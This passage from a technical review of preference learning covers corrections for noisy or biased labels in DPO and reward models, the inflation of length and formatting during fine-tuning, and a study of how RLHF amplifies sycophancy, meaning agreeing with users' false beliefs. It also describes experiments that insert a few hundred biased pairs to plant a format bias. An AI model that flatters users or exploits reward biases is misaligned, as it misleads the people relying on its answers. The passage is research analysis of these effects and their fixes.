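The average of this corrected loss over random flips equals the loss on the clean labels. An earlier method, Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), minimizes (1 − ε)L + εL′. It keeps the model from assigning any label too extreme a probability, but it pulls the learned share towards 50% rather than restoring the true share.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose another loss, UDPO. If g is the winner's score minus the loser's, it is

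−log[(eᵍ + a) / (eᵍ + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives (1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g), the probability of the recorded label under random flips. UDPO is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood for the flip model, apart from a constant. CrowdBT reduces to the same method if all raters are equally reliable.

The table shows what a model would learn with each loss for the example pair, given many labels and the ability to fit them exactly. The true share is 62%.

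| Loss | Random flips, data show 57% | Shared bias, data show 43% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57% | 43% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 54% | 46% |
| rDPO or UDPO, ε = 0.2 | 62% | 38% |
| rDPO or UDPO, ε = 0.4 | 87% | 13% |

The last row matters because Wang and colleagues recommend a high value of a when the flip rate is unknown. They prove that UDPO still finds the best solution if the data are cleaner than assumed. But their proof assumes that every true preference is certain, so overconfidence cannot be an error. If people would really split 62 to 38, too high a value exaggerates the gap. When people share a bias, it exaggerates the wrong answer's lead. Wang and colleagues extend the result to flip rates that differ between pairs, but every rate must stay below one half, which is not the case when a bias reverses the majority.

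Even when the loss is corrected with the right flip rate ε, training on flipped labels takes more comparisons to reach the same accuracy as training on clean labels. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, it takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, which is 2.8 times as many with 20% flips and 25 times with 40%.

Symmetric losses avoid the need to know ε. If ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) always equals the same constant K, then the average loss under random flips is

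(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) + εK.

When the loss is symmetric, label flips multiply the expected loss by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the probability that a label is wrong, and add a constant, so the same scores minimize it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that rewards learned with such losses keep the right ranking under noisy labels, which is enough to improve the policy. But if more than half the labels for a pair are wrong, 1 − 2ε is negative, and minimizing the loss ranks the wrong answer higher.

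### How well the corrections handle random flips

When the errors match the assumption, the gains can be large. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to compute the preferences, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. On the classifier's scale, rDPO's reviews averaged 0.99, as high as with DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the flipped labels averaged 0.88, and cDPO averaged 0.83.

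Wang and colleagues flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in two human preference datasets and had GPT-5 compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. For Llama-3.2-3B, UDPO's average win rate was 85.9%, compared with 71.4% for DPO and 84.7% for rDPO. IPO, which changes the shape of the loss without assuming any flip rate, reached 81.8%. Much of the improvement over DPO may therefore come from training less aggressively on labels the model already fits.

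rDPO did much worse in a test by Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*. As they raised the share of randomly flipped labels from 5% to 30%, its win rate against DPO trained on the original labels fell from 49% to 27%. A reward model judged the answers to only 80 prompts, but the drop is too large to be chance. One possible cause is that rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the pull of every label, so the model keeps moving even after it agrees with the label.

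### Errors that depend on the pair

Raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts this probability from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is to the model, and the model's own scores. If the probability exceeds one half, training reverses the label.

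The length features are the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference in their lengths. Both stay the same when the answers swap places, so FA-DPO can learn that people make more mistakes with long answers, but not that they tend to prefer the longer one.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to a simulated model that used the same kinds of features as the method. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, a small model trained with FA-DPO ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 52% for DPO and 48% for rDPO. This is strong evidence that modeling the flips helps when the features describe them well.

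Other methods infer errors from the model's disagreement with the labels. PLC-DPO divides each label's influence among three possibilities: the label is correct, it is reversed, or the answers are tied. With 30% of labels flipped at random, it won 62% of comparisons in the test where rDPO won 27%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the model's scores may mislead the method if the model and its starting version share systematic errors.

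In RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues give each label a weight between 1 (trust it) and 0 (reverse it). They also show that a single label gives limited evidence of whether it was flipped. If the true gap d is known and a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped, even the best rule for detecting flips errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 38% for a gap of 0.5 and 5% for a gap of 3. Finding every flip among 100,000 comparisons would require gaps of around 11.5 or more.

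RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO fit, and its guarantee requires that fit to point in the right direction. In a language model test, its win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. But if most raters share a bias toward longer responses, the starting fit already rewards length.

### Which errors the tests contained

Most of these tests don't include a bias shared by the annotators. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), for instance, tests its method with labels flipped uniformly and with flips concentrated on close pairs, where wrong labels were especially damaging in Wu's simulation. By contrast, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, gave 60 simulated annotators a preference for answers signed with certain kinds of names.

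| Method | Source | Errors added in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | Bukharin and colleagues | Random flips in text data; pair-dependent errors and short-sightedness in robot simulations |
| rDPO | Chowdhury and colleagues | Random flips |
| UDPO | Wang and colleagues | Flips at a fixed rate |
| FA-DPO | Xu and colleagues | Pair-dependent flips |
| PLC-DPO | Cho and colleagues | Random flips, corrupted hard pairs and ties |
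| RW-DPO | Luo and colleagues | Random and pair-dependent flips |
| BA-DPO | Ferrara and colleagues | Directional bias |

The names in the signatures signaled gender and race, and the annotators' average preference for each favored attribute was about 1.0 in log-odds. The model initially used both kinds of signature equally often, but after ordinary DPO it used the favored kind with probability 0.96. Correcting for random flips would have made the labels more biased. When two answers are equally good, a bias of 1.0 leads annotators to choose the one with the favored signature 73% of the time. Correcting for 20% random flips raises this to 89%, which doubles the learned preference in log-odds.

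BA-DPO instead adds a separate bias term for the signature and leaves that term out of the trained model. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift. But the developer must name the attribute in advance and still cannot infer the annotators' shared level of bias from their choices. By default, the method sets that level by keeping the attribute as common as it was in the starting model's answers, which is a decision about what the model should do rather than an estimate from the labels.

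## Length preference and its growth during fine-tuning

People choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter, partly because longer answers tend to say more. A reward model can learn this preference, and fine-tuning can then turn a small difference in reward into a large change in how a language model writes.

### How much longer the preferred answers are

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured the preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. One contains nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives average lengths for another set of human preferences.

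| Who chose | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users | 192 words | 160 words | 20% |
| People, in *Preference learning in shades of gray* | 956 characters | 940 characters | 2% |
| GPT-4, in AlpacaEval | 325 words | 239 words | 36% |
| GPT-4, in UltraFeedback | 198 words | 175 words | 13% |

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may explain why length mattered less there than in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave only an overall preference.

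The crowdworkers in the study by Koo and colleagues showed almost no preference, choosing the longer answer 52% of the time. As judges, GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT chose it 56%, 63% and 66% of the time. How much people favor length therefore depends heavily on which answers they compare. The Arena votes cover more than 70 models, and if the better models also write more, their wins make users seem to prefer longer answers even if they don't care about length.

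*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates people's ratings of AI answers to features of the text, controlling for the prompt, the answer's position and the model that wrote it. Length had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. The association with length was smaller, at 1.84 points, when people rated two answers from the same model later in a conversation.

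### Length or content

These figures don't show whether people like length itself, because two answers from the same model to the same prompt can still differ in how much they explain. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and a good answer probably needs to be longer in those cases.

A better test changes the length and keeps the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had GPT-4o lengthen an answer while changing nothing else, then shorten the result, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three online raters compared the two versions of each of 100 answers. The longer version won 30 (33.7%) of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. This preference for the shorter version is too lopsided to be chance, and it is the opposite of the preference in the Arena votes.

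The most likely explanation is that people value what longer answers usually contain and mildly dislike extra words that don't add it. But the rewriting also changed the style. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a dense one about "cardiovascular system functionality", with some new details. Raters may have rejected the dense style, so longer answers in clear prose might have done better.

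*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that higher preference scores were associated with lower scores on safety-critical criteria.

### What reward models make of it

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained reward models on three datasets and measured the correlation between their scores and answer length. It was 0.72 for WebGPT, where people had compared answers to general questions. It was 0.55 for Stack, which uses votes on technical answers, and 0.67 for RLCD, where the labels depend on how a model had been told to write each answer.

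Reward scores can have a 0.72 correlation with answer length even if raters only slightly prefer longer answers. The WebGPT reward model agreed with only 61.5% of held-out human choices, so it had learned little about what separates good answers from bad. When a model has learned little else, even a small reward for length can account for most of the variation in its scores. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by length, the correlation disappeared and agreement fell to 52.6%, close to chance.

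*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared people and models directly on length and four other features: list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. The researchers tested four reward models and three LLM judges on rewritten pairs like those for length, with 100 pairs per feature. Online raters judged every feature except vagueness, which three of the researchers judged because the questions required technical knowledge.

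The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models favored lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often. The LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

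People and reward models would differ somewhat even if the models had learned people's preferences perfectly. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time, an accurate reward model scores the longer answer slightly higher every time, so it favors that answer in 100% of pairs. But this can't explain the result for length, because the rates for people and models were on opposite sides of 50%.

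The 39.4% rate of conflict between models and human majorities is harder to interpret. The agreement statistics imply that all three raters chose the same version in only 14 of the 89 length pairs, so most majorities were two to one. Even an unbiased model would often disagree with majorities that narrow.

The researchers then looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A model could learn to favor both features from these labels. The labels explain the preference for length less well. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter version. The models' preference for length must have come from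 something other than people choosing longer answers more often, perhaps from features that accompany length.

To fix the biases, the researchers trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 constructed pairs per feature. For each pair, they had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to a rejected answer, then labeled the original preferred answer as better than this new version. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

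| Feature | Change in how often models favor it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The method clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. For length, the models' preference fell, but it isn't clear that they agreed with people any more than before. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the share of longer versions preferred from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human 33.7%. It also lowered scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by about 0.9%. The researchers assumed, without new human comparisons, that the added feature makes an answer worse. They also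 did not fine-tune a language model with the corrected rewards.

### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of data can create a format bias. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. They always labeled the formatted answer as better, without human judges. The table shows how often the resulting reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs.

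| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

This is less surprising than the small percentages make it seem. Once the researchers had removed all other lists, the added pairs were the model's only evidence about lists, and in every one the preferred answer was the one with a list. In the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of features, no finite weight for lists fits these pairs best, because a larger weight always makes the recorded choices more probable. The tens of thousands of other pairs do not affect this weight, because neither answer in them has a list.

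A feature's weight depends on how one-sided the choices are among pairs that differ in that feature. Few pairs differ in a rare feature, such as an emoji or a stock phrase, so a handful of biased comparisons can easily create a bias by accident. Length differs in almost every pair, so 500 biased comparisons among 70,000 would hardly change its weight.

### How fine-tuning enlarges a small reward

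As explained earlier, fine-tuning aims for π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/τ) / Z. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 to the score for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), regardless of quality. Raters with this bias would choose the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time if it had 100 extra tokens. With τ = 0.1, fine-tuning multiplies that answer's odds against the shorter one by

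exp(0.3/0.1) = e³ ≈ 20.

For an answer with 200 extra tokens, the factor is about 400.

These are odds between two particular answers. How much the average length grows also depends on how often the starting model writes long answers. To find out, let x(a) be any feature of an answer, such as its length, and write E₀ for an average over the starting model's answers. With k = 1/τ, the average of x after fine-tuning is

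M(k) = E₀[x·exp(kr)] / E₀[exp(kr)].

By the quotient rule, the derivative of M is the average of x times r minus the product of their averages, which is the covariance of x and r:

M′(k) = E[xr] − E[x]E[r] = Cov(x, r).

The averages here are over the answers of the model fine-tuned with that value of k. At k = 0 this is the starting model, so when fine-tuning is weak,

change in the average of x ≈ Cov₀(x, r)/τ,

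where Cov₀ is the covariance under the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this rule along with an exact version for any τ, in which exp(r/τ) replaces r and the covariance is divided by Z instead of τ.

For length, write the reward as r = q + cx, where q is quality, x is length in hundreds of tokens and c = 0.3. Then

Cov₀(x, r) = Cov₀(x, q) + c·Var₀(x).

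If answer lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tokens and are unrelated to quality, the average answer grows by 0.3 × 0.5² / 0.1 = 0.75 hundred tokens, or 75 tokens. The first-order rule is exact for normal distributions. With a standard deviation of 20 tokens, the average grows by only 12 tokens, because the starting model produces few long answers for fine-tuning to favor.

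The other term, Cov₀(x, q), can make answers longer even without a length bias, when better answers tend to be longer. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.2 with length, this term adds another 50 tokens. Growth in length after fine-tuning is therefore not proof of a length bias, and the 75 tokens that came from the bias can't be inferred from the total growth of 125 tokens alone.

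### Growth in experiments

Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models with proximal policy optimization (PPO) on their three datasets. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a target of 120 to 250 tokens. The win rates below are against the starting model. Simulated raters built from OpenAI models judged responses to 500 prompts per dataset.

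| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After PPO with τ three times as large | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the share of the reward increase not due to length, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token steps and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The 2% share for WebGPT is uncertain because answers from before and after training had few lengths in common. With the larger τ, the lengths overlapped more, and the share was 15%.

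The length-only reward did as well as the learned one, although it contained no information about quality. The simulated raters may have favored length too, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training on length did (141 tokens compared with 118), but those answers won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description to reach the target length.

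By the first-order rule, tripling τ should cut the growth in length by two thirds. On WebGPT the growth fell even more, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it barely fell, possibly because those answers were already close to the maximum length, and on RLCD it rose slightly. The rule describes the optimum, and PPO may stop well short of it. The simulated raters preferred standard PPO to PPO with the larger τ on all three datasets, so raising τ lost some of the improvement along with the length.

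Zhang and colleagues compared several fine-tuning methods using a reward model biased toward bold text and lists. Ordinary DPO on 60,000 prompts made both more common. With iterative DPO, which trains in rounds on the model's own new answers, they were about as common after one round of 20,000 prompts and then became more so.

The formula suggests one reason. Zhang and colleagues replaced the starting model with the latest one at the beginning of each round, so the restraint no longer held the model close to where it first began. If three rounds each reached their optimum, the result would be

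π₃(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(3r(a)/τ),

the same as dividing τ by three. The twentyfold increase for an answer with 100 extra tokens would become an increase of about 8,000 times. PPO also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO, but its initial KL coefficient was 0.01 compared with 0.1 for DPO, which may account for part of the difference.

### Agreeing with the user

Shapira and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Here x(a) is 1 if answer a endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of x is the share p of agreeing answers. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among the rest. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of agreement, p/(1 − p), by m₁/m₀.

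Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When τ is large, this means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When τ is small, a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and 10% score 5. Agreeing answers then average 1 and correcting answers average 0.5. If the starting model agrees half the time, fine-tuning with τ = 10 raises agreement to 51%, but τ = 1 lowers it to 15%, because the model shifts towards the correcting answers that score 5.

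If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is enough data, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. This average is taken over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and it equals the gap in average reward. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of the time and the tenth wins 2% of the time, agreement wins 54% overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

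If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold exactly, the average log-odds have to exceed a margin that depends on how badly the model fits. When all probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average, the margin is 0.22.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions to which the user adds a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for 30% to 40% of prompts.

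They next had a different language model write N answers to each prompt without those instructions, and kept the answer with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreement had received a higher reward and fell on the others. This was expected, since the same reward model was used to sort the prompts and choose the answers, but it shows that the measurement also applies to ordinary answers from another model.

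The evidence is weaker for the claim that human raters cause the problem:

- On 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward models favored correction.
- The two sets of instructions also produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so a reward for length could look like a reward for agreement.
- Some prompts contained no false belief. One asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue.
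- Shapira and colleagues collected no human choices. They rely on earlier work which found that people favor answers matching the user's beliefs, whereas the raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose the flattering version only about half the time. Those raters judged questions that expressed opinions, however, not factual mistakes.

A public model fine-tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model. This fits the theory but doesn't test it closely, because the researchers did not train that model with the rewards they had measured.

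Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from growing is

max(0, τ log(m₁/m₀)).

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 0.2 higher than corrections, meaning raters choose them 55% of the time. With τ = 0.1, fine-tuning raises agreement to 76%. A penalty of 0.2 on agreeing answers keeps it at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the ordinary fine-tuned model in KL divergence.

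They have not tested the penalty in training. It requires a detector that recognizes agreement, including by tone or selective emphasis, and the developer has to know which of the user's beliefs are false. Fine-tuning might also produce answers that agree in ways the detector misses. Even with a perfect detector, the penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, so a model that initially endorsed 30% of false beliefs would still endorse 30%.

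## Correcting for length in reward models and direct preference optimization

A model can fit the comparisons equally well whether all, some or none of the length effect counts as quality, so every correction for length needs an assumption from outside the data. Developers have used five main approaches.

| Approach | Assumption that separates length from quality | Closest older statistical tool |
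|---|---|---|
| Subtract a length term | The developer knows how strongly raters favor length | A Bradley–Terry model with a length covariate and a preset coefficient |
| Learn the length effect | Training assigns the effect to the right part of the model | The same covariate with a fitted coefficient or curve |
| Require independence | Quality is unrelated to length | Regression of scores on length, keeping the residuals |
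| Rewrite the answers | The rewrite changes only length or only content | Variation within one item |
| Edit the trained model | One direction in the network represents length and little else | Variation within one item, applied to the network's features |

### Subtracting a length term

The simplest correction is to subtract cℓ(a) from the score of answer a, where ℓ(a) is the answer's length in tokens and c is a constant the developer chooses. If a reward model adds 0.3 per 100 tokens regardless of quality, c = 0.003 removes the bias exactly.

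DPO has no separate score from which to subtract anything. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore put the penalty into the fine-tuning objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. With r(a) − cℓ(a) in place of r(a), the optimal model is

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp((r(a) − cℓ(a))/τ) / Z.

Solving for the score gives

r(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + cℓ(a) + τ log Z,

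and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(a beats b) = σ(τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − τ log(π(b)/π₀(b)) + c(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b))).

This is a Bradley–Terry model with length as a covariate. The length term accounts for part of a long answer's win, so the language model learns less from that win. With c = 0.01, a winner that is 100 tokens longer starts training with a weight of σ(−1) = 0.27, and one that is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. In ordinary DPO, both start at 0.5.

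Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences about dialogue and summaries. The preferred dialogue answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. The penalty kept answer lengths much closer to the starting model's. GPT-4 compared 256 answers per setting with the answers people had preferred. At the same τ, the penalty did not significantly change the win rate. Ordinary DPO could also produce short answers, but only with a strong KL restraint. When both methods produced answers of equal length, the penalized models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

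The dialogue setting, c = 0.01, implies that when two answers are equally good and one is 100 tokens longer, people choose the longer one 73% of the time. The length difference in the data was small, so the raters' preference was probably weaker than this, and the penalty may also have offset lengthening that arose during training. DPO's implicit reward, τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers. Part of this relationship is automatic, because the reward is a sum over tokens and each token the trained model writes adds a positive amount on average.

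### Fitting the coefficient

BA-DPO replaces the preset c with a coefficient that it estimates during training. Ferrara and colleagues represent length with a yes-or-no covariate that marks whether an answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. They tested BA-DPO on MultiPref, using 30,847 choices by 227 people, and trained models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The baselines included SamPO, which adjusts DPO's sums for the number of tokens.

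The accuracy gap in the table is a model's accuracy at predicting people's held-out choices when one answer is long by this definition, minus its accuracy when neither is, in percentage points.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Accuracy gap | Tokens, 8B model | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, one coefficient for all raters | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
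| Length-regularized DPO, c = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added. Length-regularized DPO removed more, but its accuracy gap became negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a reversed bias. A gap of zero is not necessarily the right target, because answers with very different lengths may also differ more in quality, which would make the choices between them easier to predict. A reward model, rather than people, judged the trained models' answers. For the 8B models its scores rose with length, so we can't tell from them which method produced the best answers.

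The coefficient and the language model can both learn the length preference, and the one that adapts faster learns more of it. BA-DPO can represent each rater's coefficient as a shared average plus an individual deviation, so that every relevant comparison moves the average. Giving each rater a separate coefficient allows exactly the same choice probabilities. But Ferrara and colleagues prove that with 227 raters, separate coefficients make the average move 227 times more slowly under gradient descent, which gives the language model more time to learn the length preference.

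A strong length penalty can also make another bias worse. With c = 0.02, length-regularized DPO shortened the 0.5B model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% for ordinary DPO. Raters had favored formatting about as strongly as length, and the penalty covered only length.

### Separate heads and fitted curves

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) assigned length and the other features of an answer to separate parts of a reward model, called experts. The model multiplies the experts' probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their log-odds, so it also resembles a Bradley–Terry model with a length term.

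ODIN, from 2024, uses a reward model with two output heads, one for quality and one for length. To keep the effect of length out of the quality score, training penalizes correlation between that score and length. Fine-tuning then uses only the quality head.

ODIN measures this correlation along a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve instead. They first train an ordinary reward model. A small network f, which sees only the length of an answer, then learns to predict the reward by maximizing

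|ρ(r(a), f(ℓ(a)))|,

where ρ is the correlation. Next, the reward model trains on the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus the same |ρ|, which it now tries to reduce. The two networks take turns every eight steps. The best possible f follows the average reward at each length, so reducing its correlation to zero would make the average reward the same at every length.

The fitted curves rose steeply for short answers and flattened for longer ones, sometimes declining slightly. A straight-line penalty can therefore subtract the wrong amount. If the bias adds 0.3 per 100 tokens up to 300 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty calibrated on short answers would subtract 1.8 from a 600-token answer, twice the 0.9 that the bias added. But even a fitted curve doesn't show how much of the increase is bias and how much is quality.

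Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B reward models on 30,000 human comparisons. They compared their method with an unmodified reward model, a plain length penalty and ODIN. They used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers or to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. GPT-4 judged the results, and their method improved the length-adjusted win rate.

The corrected reward model predicted human choices more accurately when people had preferred the shorter answer and less accurately when they had preferred the longer one. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model had stopped using length as a shortcut. However, accuracy would change in the same way if the correction had stopped the model from rewarding real quality that tends to accompany length.

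### Requiring independence from length

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a causal definition, under which a reward is free of length bias if changing only an answer's length would not change its score. They did not have the pairs of answers needed to test this directly, so they used a consequence of their causal diagram, that an unbiased reward must be statistically independent of length.

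To impose this, they sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₙ).

Here Pₘ and Pₙ are the distributions of rewards in two bins, and the sum covers all pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two distributions are, including their spread and shape, so the penalty accounts for more than differences in average reward.

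Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence between reward and length is necessary but not sufficient for an unbiased reward in their diagram. It may not be necessary outside that diagram, because if skilled writers produce answers that are both longer and better, a reward that responds only to content will still be higher for long answers.

A second version of their method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. If preferred answers are more common among long ones, the average reward can still rise with length, even when reward and length are unrelated within each group. The reward can therefore still reflect some real quality that goes with length, but it can also reflect raters' bias, because their labels determine the groups.

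Wang and colleagues report that their method reduced length bias, sycophancy and two other biases. In the sycophancy test, which used Llama-3 8B, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. Because they created this correlation between the phrase and the preferred answer, they knew what the method should remove.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that forcing the distributions to match can erase real differences between groups of answers. Their method, DIR, works with the relation between the two answers in a pair, such as which one is longer. It aims to maximize

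I(preference; answers) − λI(preference; b),

where b is the suspected bias attribute and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Neither quantity is easy to calculate. The usual Bradley–Terry loss provides a lower bound for the first. For the second, an additional network q tries to guess b from the reward model's internal representation H of the pair. The penalty is

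average of log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ),

where i is the pair in question and j is drawn from the whole batch. If the first answer is longer in half the pairs and q always gives the correct attribute a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.10. If q can only guess, it is zero. The reward model therefore learns to hide which answer is longer.

Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, formatting and sycophancy. They report that it did better than earlier corrections on reward-model benchmarks and on tests of the fine-tuned models. The tests of the fine-tuned models included mathematics and knowledge questions with checkable answers, as well as tasks scored by LLM judges.

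### When longer answers really are better

Suppose four answers have the true qualities in the table, and raters add 0.1 for every 100 words. The reward model learns the sum of true quality and this bonus. A straight line fitted to its scores against length rises by 0.38 per 100 words, so removing the correlation with length means subtracting 0.38 per 100 words.

| Answer | Words | True quality | Learned score | After removing the correlation |
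|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.28 |
| B | 200 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| C | 300 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.44 |
| D | 400 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.12 |

The learned scores rank the answers correctly despite the bias, but the correction puts B above D, the best answer, and puts A, the worst, above C. Subtracting 0.1 per 100 words would have restored the true qualities, but the rule also subtracts the 0.28 per 100 words that comes from longer answers being better. The last column would be the same whatever the bias was. If raters added 0.5 per 100 words, for example, the line would rise by 0.78 per 100 words, and the rule would subtract all of it.

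If the correlation between quality and length is ρ, the rule removes a fraction ρ² of the variance in quality. The correlation in this example is 0.87, so the rule removes three quarters. With a correlation of 0.3, it would remove only 9%, and the correction could be worthwhile if the length bias were strong.

Stricter independence rules have the same problem. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 60% of pairs. If the answers are in random order and a reward model's choices contain no information about which one is longer, the model picks the longer one half the time. It must be wrong in at least 10% of pairs, however much data it is trained on. In practice, a moderate penalty weight λ allows some dependence on length, but the developer has to choose how much.

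In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length. Their method adjusts the reward according to the prompt, since a request for a proof may need a longer answer than a request for a date.

### Rewriting the answers

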